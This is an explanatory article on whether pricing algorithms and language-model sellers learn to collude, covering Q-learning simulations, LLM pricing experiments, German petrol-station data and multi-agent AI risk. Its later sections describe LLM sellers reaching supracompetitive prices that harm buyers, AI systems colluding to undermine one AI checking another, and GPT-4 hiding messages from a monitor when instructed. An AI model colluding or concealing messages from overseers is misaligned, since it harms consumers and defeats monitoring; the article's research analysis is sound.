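Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched each frozen algorithm with rivals that followed fixed rules. One rival played grim trigger and started at a high price, so an algorithm could have kept prices high by not undercutting. Within four periods, 1,577 of the 2,048 algorithms undercut it and set off permanently low prices. The researchers had written two working punishment rules by hand into Q-tables of the same size, so the algorithms' tables were large enough to hold such a rule. However, the algorithms had never met a grim-trigger rival, and with learning off they could not adapt to it. Their failure shows that they had no general rule for dealing with a punisher, but not how they would treat the partner they had trained with.

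### Whether a better strategy would pay

The most direct test of deterrence is whether a seller could earn more against the partner it trained with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first confirmed that a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs, or 92 percent. The seller gained 0.035 on average in the period of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards.

They then calculated the best response to each frozen rival, letting the seller choose any price in any situation, with no time limit. Switching to the best response raised the seller's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 algorithms were already playing a best response, and only one pair had two that were. This evidence suggests that the rival's reaction deters a single price cut but not a well-planned series of price changes.

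A seller probably can't gain this much by undercutting alone. If its rival always charged 1.78, a seller that undercut it in every period would earn only about 10 percent more. The best plans must often involve leading the rival to charge a higher price and then undercutting it. To find such a plan, the seller would have to know its rival's table or experiment for a long time at its own expense.

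The finding conflicts with the 2020 paper. In half of its sessions, both sellers played a best response on the path of play, and the average seller lost only 0.2 percent of its profit by not playing one. Calvano and colleagues concluded that even a very clever opponent could gain little by exploiting a trained algorithm.

Part of the explanation may be how each team calculated the best response. Calvano and colleagues held the rival's strategy fixed and solved a system of linear equations for the true value of each price in each situation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take this to mean that Calvano's team tested one price change at a time, with the seller then returning to its learned strategy. Their reading fits the mathematics, because linear equations can give the value of continuing with a known strategy but not the value of the best possible plan, which requires choosing the best price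 again in every later situation. But the 2020 paper describes the result as the best response to the rival's strategy, so it is unclear from the text which of the two values the team calculated.

If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, the two sets of figures are compatible. The 2020 paper reports an average loss of 1.8 percent over all 225 situations. With δ at 0.95, a plan that gained 1 percent of discounted profit at every step would gain up to 20 percent in total.

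The two studies also trained their sellers differently. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained each pair for a fixed two million periods and moved it to a random situation every 10,000 periods, while the 2020 sessions ran without interruption until the strategies stopped changing. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs the 2020 way, the average gain from a best response fell to 10.4 percent. Five pairs are too few to estimate how often both sellers play a best response, but the gain is still about fifty times the 0.2 percent loss reported in 2020, so differences in training are unlikely to explain most of the conflict. Both teams have published their code, so anyone could run both calculations on the same finished strategies and compare the results.

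## Other algorithms, real markets and the argument about multi-agent risk

When algorithms charge high prices without punishing rivals that undercut them, Calvano and colleagues attribute those prices to a failure to learn. If that were always true, such prices would disappear once firms had better algorithms.

### High prices without threats

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved that it is not always true. In the simpler of their two markets, two sellers have no costs, buyers will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller gets all the sales. One seller, the leader, commits to a no-regret algorithm. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) defines regret as the average amount per round by which an algorithm earned less than the best single fixed choice would have earned. A no-regret algorithm reduces this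 shortfall towards zero over time, whatever its rival does. Exp3, which den Boer and colleagues tested against Q-learning, has a guarantee of this kind.

The other seller, the follower, then chooses how to set its prices against the leader's algorithm. If the follower earns at least as much as it would with random prices, both sellers earn a substantial share of the monopoly revenue. This holds even if the follower draws its prices from a fixed distribution and ignores what the leader does. The theorems guarantee only a small share, but numerical results put it at 2/*e*, or about 0.74.

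Sellers could reach that figure in the following way. Suppose the follower sets a price of 1 in 37 percent of periods and otherwise draws a price between 0.37 and 1, so that its price is above *p* with probability 0.37/*p*. A leader that charges any price *p* in that range then earns *p* × 0.37/*p* = 0.37 on average. If the follower makes high prices very slightly more profitable for the leader, the leader learns to charge just under 1. It then sells only when the follower charges 1, and earns 0.37 per period on average. The follower sells in all other periods, at lower prices, and also earns 0.37 on average. Together they earn 0.74, although competition would push the price close to zero.

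The follower makes no threats, because its prices do not depend on the leader's. It still has a reason not to undercut more often. If it always charged 0.90, for example, the leader would learn to charge slightly less and take all the sales. When the leader uses a stricter kind of no-regret algorithm, the follower can draw its prices from a fixed distribution such that neither seller would gain by switching to any other algorithm. High prices without explicit threats therefore need not come from poor algorithms. But the leader's adjustment works somewhat like a punishment, since a follower that undercuts it too often loses later profit. The result also depends on the sellers pricing in different ways, because prices become competitive if both use the stricter kind of algorithm.

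A September 2026 experiment produced high prices among sellers that could not retaliate. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) used Calvano et al.'s 2020 market with 33 prices and a much smaller Q-table. The researchers attached a small language model to each table, but the table determined the preferred price. In half the runs, each of four algorithms kept the same partner for all 8,000 rounds. In the other half, the researchers reshuffled the pairs every 50 rounds on average. They also randomly varied whether sellers could see each other's past prices and whether sellers could send messages.

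Keeping the same partner rather than changing partners raised Δ, averaged over training, by 0.27 (95 percent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35). The difference was positive in all 20 pairs of runs. Arslan and colleagues had registered this test in advance. They then split the runs by whether sellers could see their rival's prices, which they had not planned. Among sellers that could not, Δ averaged 0.53 with a permanent partner and 0.23 with changing ones. Random pricing would have given 0.38, so the gap reflects both higher profits with a permanent partner and lower profits with changing ones. By the end of training, the gap among these sellers had grown to 0.52, but among sellers that could see their rival's prices it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

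A Q-table that does not record the rival's price cannot respond to a price cut, so these sellers were missing a profitable opportunity. When sellers kept the same partner, a cut would have raised profit immediately and drawn no response in 80 percent of the cases tested, so the high prices are not collusion by Harrington's definition. The researchers suspect the mechanism that Banchio and Mantegazza described, in which two learners' estimates move together because the learners repeatedly interact. About half of the researchers' predictions from this explanation were correct.

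The experiment also casts doubt on how much the forced price-cut test can show. A seller that always charges whatever price earns it the most in the current round will also lower its price when its rival does. Where the rival could see the cut, this ordinary reaction accounted for a third to a half of what looked like punishment. After subtracting it, the researchers could not tell whether sellers with permanent partners punished more.

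### Language models as sellers

Large language models can set prices without the long training that Q-learning needs. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the simulated market from Calvano et al. (2020) for 300 periods. In each period, each copy received the market history of the last 100 periods, its own notes from the previous period and an instruction to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation. The copies could not exchange messages, and nobody told them that their competitor was also a program.

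The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each, and prices exceeded the competitive level under both. One version included an instruction not to take actions that undermine profitability, and it led to profits close to the monopoly level and sometimes to prices above the monopoly price. The other included a reminder that charging less than the competitor usually leads to more sales, and prices averaged 1.69.

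In February 2026, Fish and colleagues used GPT-5.2, a model released two months earlier, to repeat the runs about protecting profitability. The average price was 1.79, but average profits correspond to a Δ of only about 0.43. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, Δ would have been nearly 0.9, so prices must have varied a lot between sellers, periods or runs.

A prompted language model differs from a Q-learner in ways that matter for the claim that collusion emerges by itself. A Q-learner starts with no knowledge of the market, whereas GPT-4 had already learned from a vast amount of text. GPT-4 did not train further during the experiment and adapted only through the price history and its own notes. Fish and colleagues think it plausible that academic papers and competition cases in the training text influence how such models price, although nobody can yet trace the behaviour to particular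 documents. Two copies of one model are also less independent than two Q-learners that each start from scratch.

The evidence that these models deter price cuts is mixed. Of 239 sentences in the models' plans that mentioned price wars, 221 were about avoiding them. Such sentences had at least a small effect on prices. When the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount.

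The models' actual responses to each other were weak. Under the instructions that produced the highest prices, a model lowered its price by about a tenth of its rival's cut in the next period. If the cut lasted, the estimates imply that the response would grow to about a fifth. By these estimates, if both sellers charged 1.78 and one moved permanently to 1.58, its rival would settle at about 1.74. The first seller would then earn roughly 0.34 per period instead of 0.32, so undercutting would be profitable. The estimates describe ordinary price movements, however, and the models might react more strongly to a large cut. Fish and colleagues also define collusion more broadly than Harrington does, counting any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design.

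In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (September 2026), the economist Jun Yeong Lee tested markets in which sellers use different models. Lee expanded the 2020 market to four sellers, which puts the competitive price at 1.33 and the monopoly price at 2.05. The sellers used the cheapest models from four companies, with as little reasoning as each allowed. Lee ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, for 200 periods per run. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods for six of the combinations.

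| Sellers | Δ | Price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

In 14 of 20 runs, the GPT sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that many buyers bought nothing, so their low Δ does not mean that they competed. Across all combinations, mixing models made no significant difference to profits, although the market with one of each model was less profitable than the average market with a single model.

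Opening prices explain part of the pattern. Every Gemini seller began at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for up to 30 periods and mostly stopped changing. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers cut their own price in the next period only 22 percent of the time and Claude sellers 18 percent. Yet undercutting can be very profitable, since a seller that charges 1.50 while the other three charge 2.05 earns 0.34 instead of 0.20. Many of these high prices therefore seem to result from sellers starting high and then experimenting little, with little to deter a seller from trying a lower price.

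### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had detailed price data for every station in the country from 2016 to 2018, but no record of which stations used the software. They counted a station as having adopted it if at least two of three measures shifted suddenly within four weeks: how often the station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it reacted to a rival. About 30 percent of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

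Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, such as having better managers. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters can make adoption cheaper for all its stations, whatever the quality of their managers. They then compared margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices.

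| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | About 38 percent higher |

In the final version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in three-station markets, where margins rose only if all three stations adopted algorithmic pricing. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, report that the later analysis used different signs of adoption and identified about 20 percent of stations as adopters. Margins still rose by almost 40 percent in small markets where every station adopted.

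These results suggest that the software weakened competition. If it had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. Margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted it, and stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately. Assad and colleagues take this as a sign that the algorithms learned tacit collusion. If they did, they learned much faster than the 2020 algorithms. A year of hourly price changes is 8,760 periods, about one hundredth of the average time those algorithms took to settle.

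The researchers cannot tell from the data what the software learned, because they did not observe which program each station used. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one developer, a2i Systems. Two stations with the same supplier might use the same pricing rule or share data through that supplier, which is different from two separate algorithms learning to collude. A programmer could also have written a rule that immediately matches every price cut, which would make undercutting unprofitable without any learning. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to examine the programs or test how they respond to price cuts.

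### From pricing algorithms to multi-agent risk

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use the 2020 paper in a broader argument about interacting AI systems. They define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems and argue that it can arise without developers intending it, because the systems may learn that it is profitable. They cite the 2020 paper as part of the evidence that pricing algorithms may sometimes learn to collude, and elsewhere write that it shows that "in simple settings, independent RL algorithms can learn to collude". RL, or reinforcement learning, is learning by trial and error. They add that most research on AI collusion is either speculative or limited to simple settings.

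This description of the setting is accurate, but it treats collusion as established and does not address the dispute over punishment. Hammond and colleagues make a stronger claim about the petrol stations, saying the results strongly suggest that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. They also say that margins in two-station markets rose by 28 percent, a figure from Assad and colleagues' 2020 working paper. Later versions of that paper give a higher figure.

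The argument from the simulations to multi-agent risk rests on four claims, which the 2020 experiment supports to different degrees.

| Claim | In the 2020 simulations |
|---|---|
| The agents learn separately | Each has its own Q-table and seeks only its own profit, but both use the same algorithm and settings and train against each other |
| Nobody tells them to collude | True, since the learning rule contains only the seller's own profit |
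| They exchange no messages | True, although each sees the other's last price |
| The joint outcome harms others | True within the simulated market, where buyers pay more |

The simulated market's demand formula implies a large harm to buyers. If both sellers charge 1.77 instead of the competitive price, buyers lose about 0.27 per period, while the sellers together gain about 0.20. The difference of about 0.07 is lost because some buyers no longer buy.

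None of the four claims requires the algorithms to punish each other for undercutting. Punishment matters for how long the harm is likely to last, but not for whether buyers pay too much. The simulations are therefore stronger evidence that separate learning algorithms can harm third parties than that the harm would continue once the algorithms' owners looked for more profitable strategies.

Applying the result to other agents requires further evidence. The experiments by Frick and Lee show that other algorithms can produce high prices, but that profits vary widely between algorithms and models. The petrol data suggest that something similar may happen in real markets, but don't show how. The evidence on more capable agents is limited, because Lee used the cheapest models available and the newest model that Fish and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2, is about a year old. Fish and colleagues also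 mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

Applying the pricing results to AI safety requires more assumptions. Hammond and colleagues warn that collusion could undermine safety methods in which one AI system checks another. In the pricing simulations, both sellers earn more when prices rise, so seeking profit can lead them to raise prices. A system that checks another would need some comparable gain from letting failures pass, and the 2020 experiment provides no evidence on whether it would have one. Hammond and colleagues also describe an experiment in which GPT-4, when instructed to hide messages, passed them undetected 26 percent of the time. That result doesn't show whether the model would do so unprompted.

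### What regulators should do

Calvano and colleagues concluded in 2020 that their findings should concern competition authorities. Authorities tolerate tacit collusion partly because they think people rarely achieve it. If algorithms achieve it more easily, a tolerant policy will miss more cases. The economists also called for more research before drawing firm conclusions, and pointed out that authorities can test a suspect algorithm directly.

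Clark and Ershov suggest testing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flagging any that respond to price cuts with a strategy that keeps prices high. They point out that people's pricing rules are hidden, whereas an algorithm's are in its code. In 2019, a British government panel on digital competition said the legal approach might need to change if more evidence emerged of algorithms coordinating on their own.

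A test that looks only for punishment would have missed the high prices among the sellers that could not see each other's prices. It could also mistake an ordinary reaction to a cheaper rival for punishment. Arslan and colleagues note that checking whether a seller could have earned more at another price would have flagged most of those cases. But one seller can pass that check and still take part in a high-price outcome, as the leader does in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model, so a regulator would have to check every seller in the market.

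Language models are harder to test because a slight change in their instructions can alter the prices they set. Asking the models about collusion does not help either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said it would not.

Den Boer and colleagues consider suspicion of self-learning pricing algorithms premature. They argue that a firm would gain little from the algorithm in the 2020 simulations, because it learns so slowly and earns less than a simple alternative. Language models weaken the objection about speed, because they reach high prices within 300 periods and need no training in the market. It is still unclear whether a firm could earn more by replacing its language model, but the weak responses to undercutting in both language-model studies suggest that it often could.
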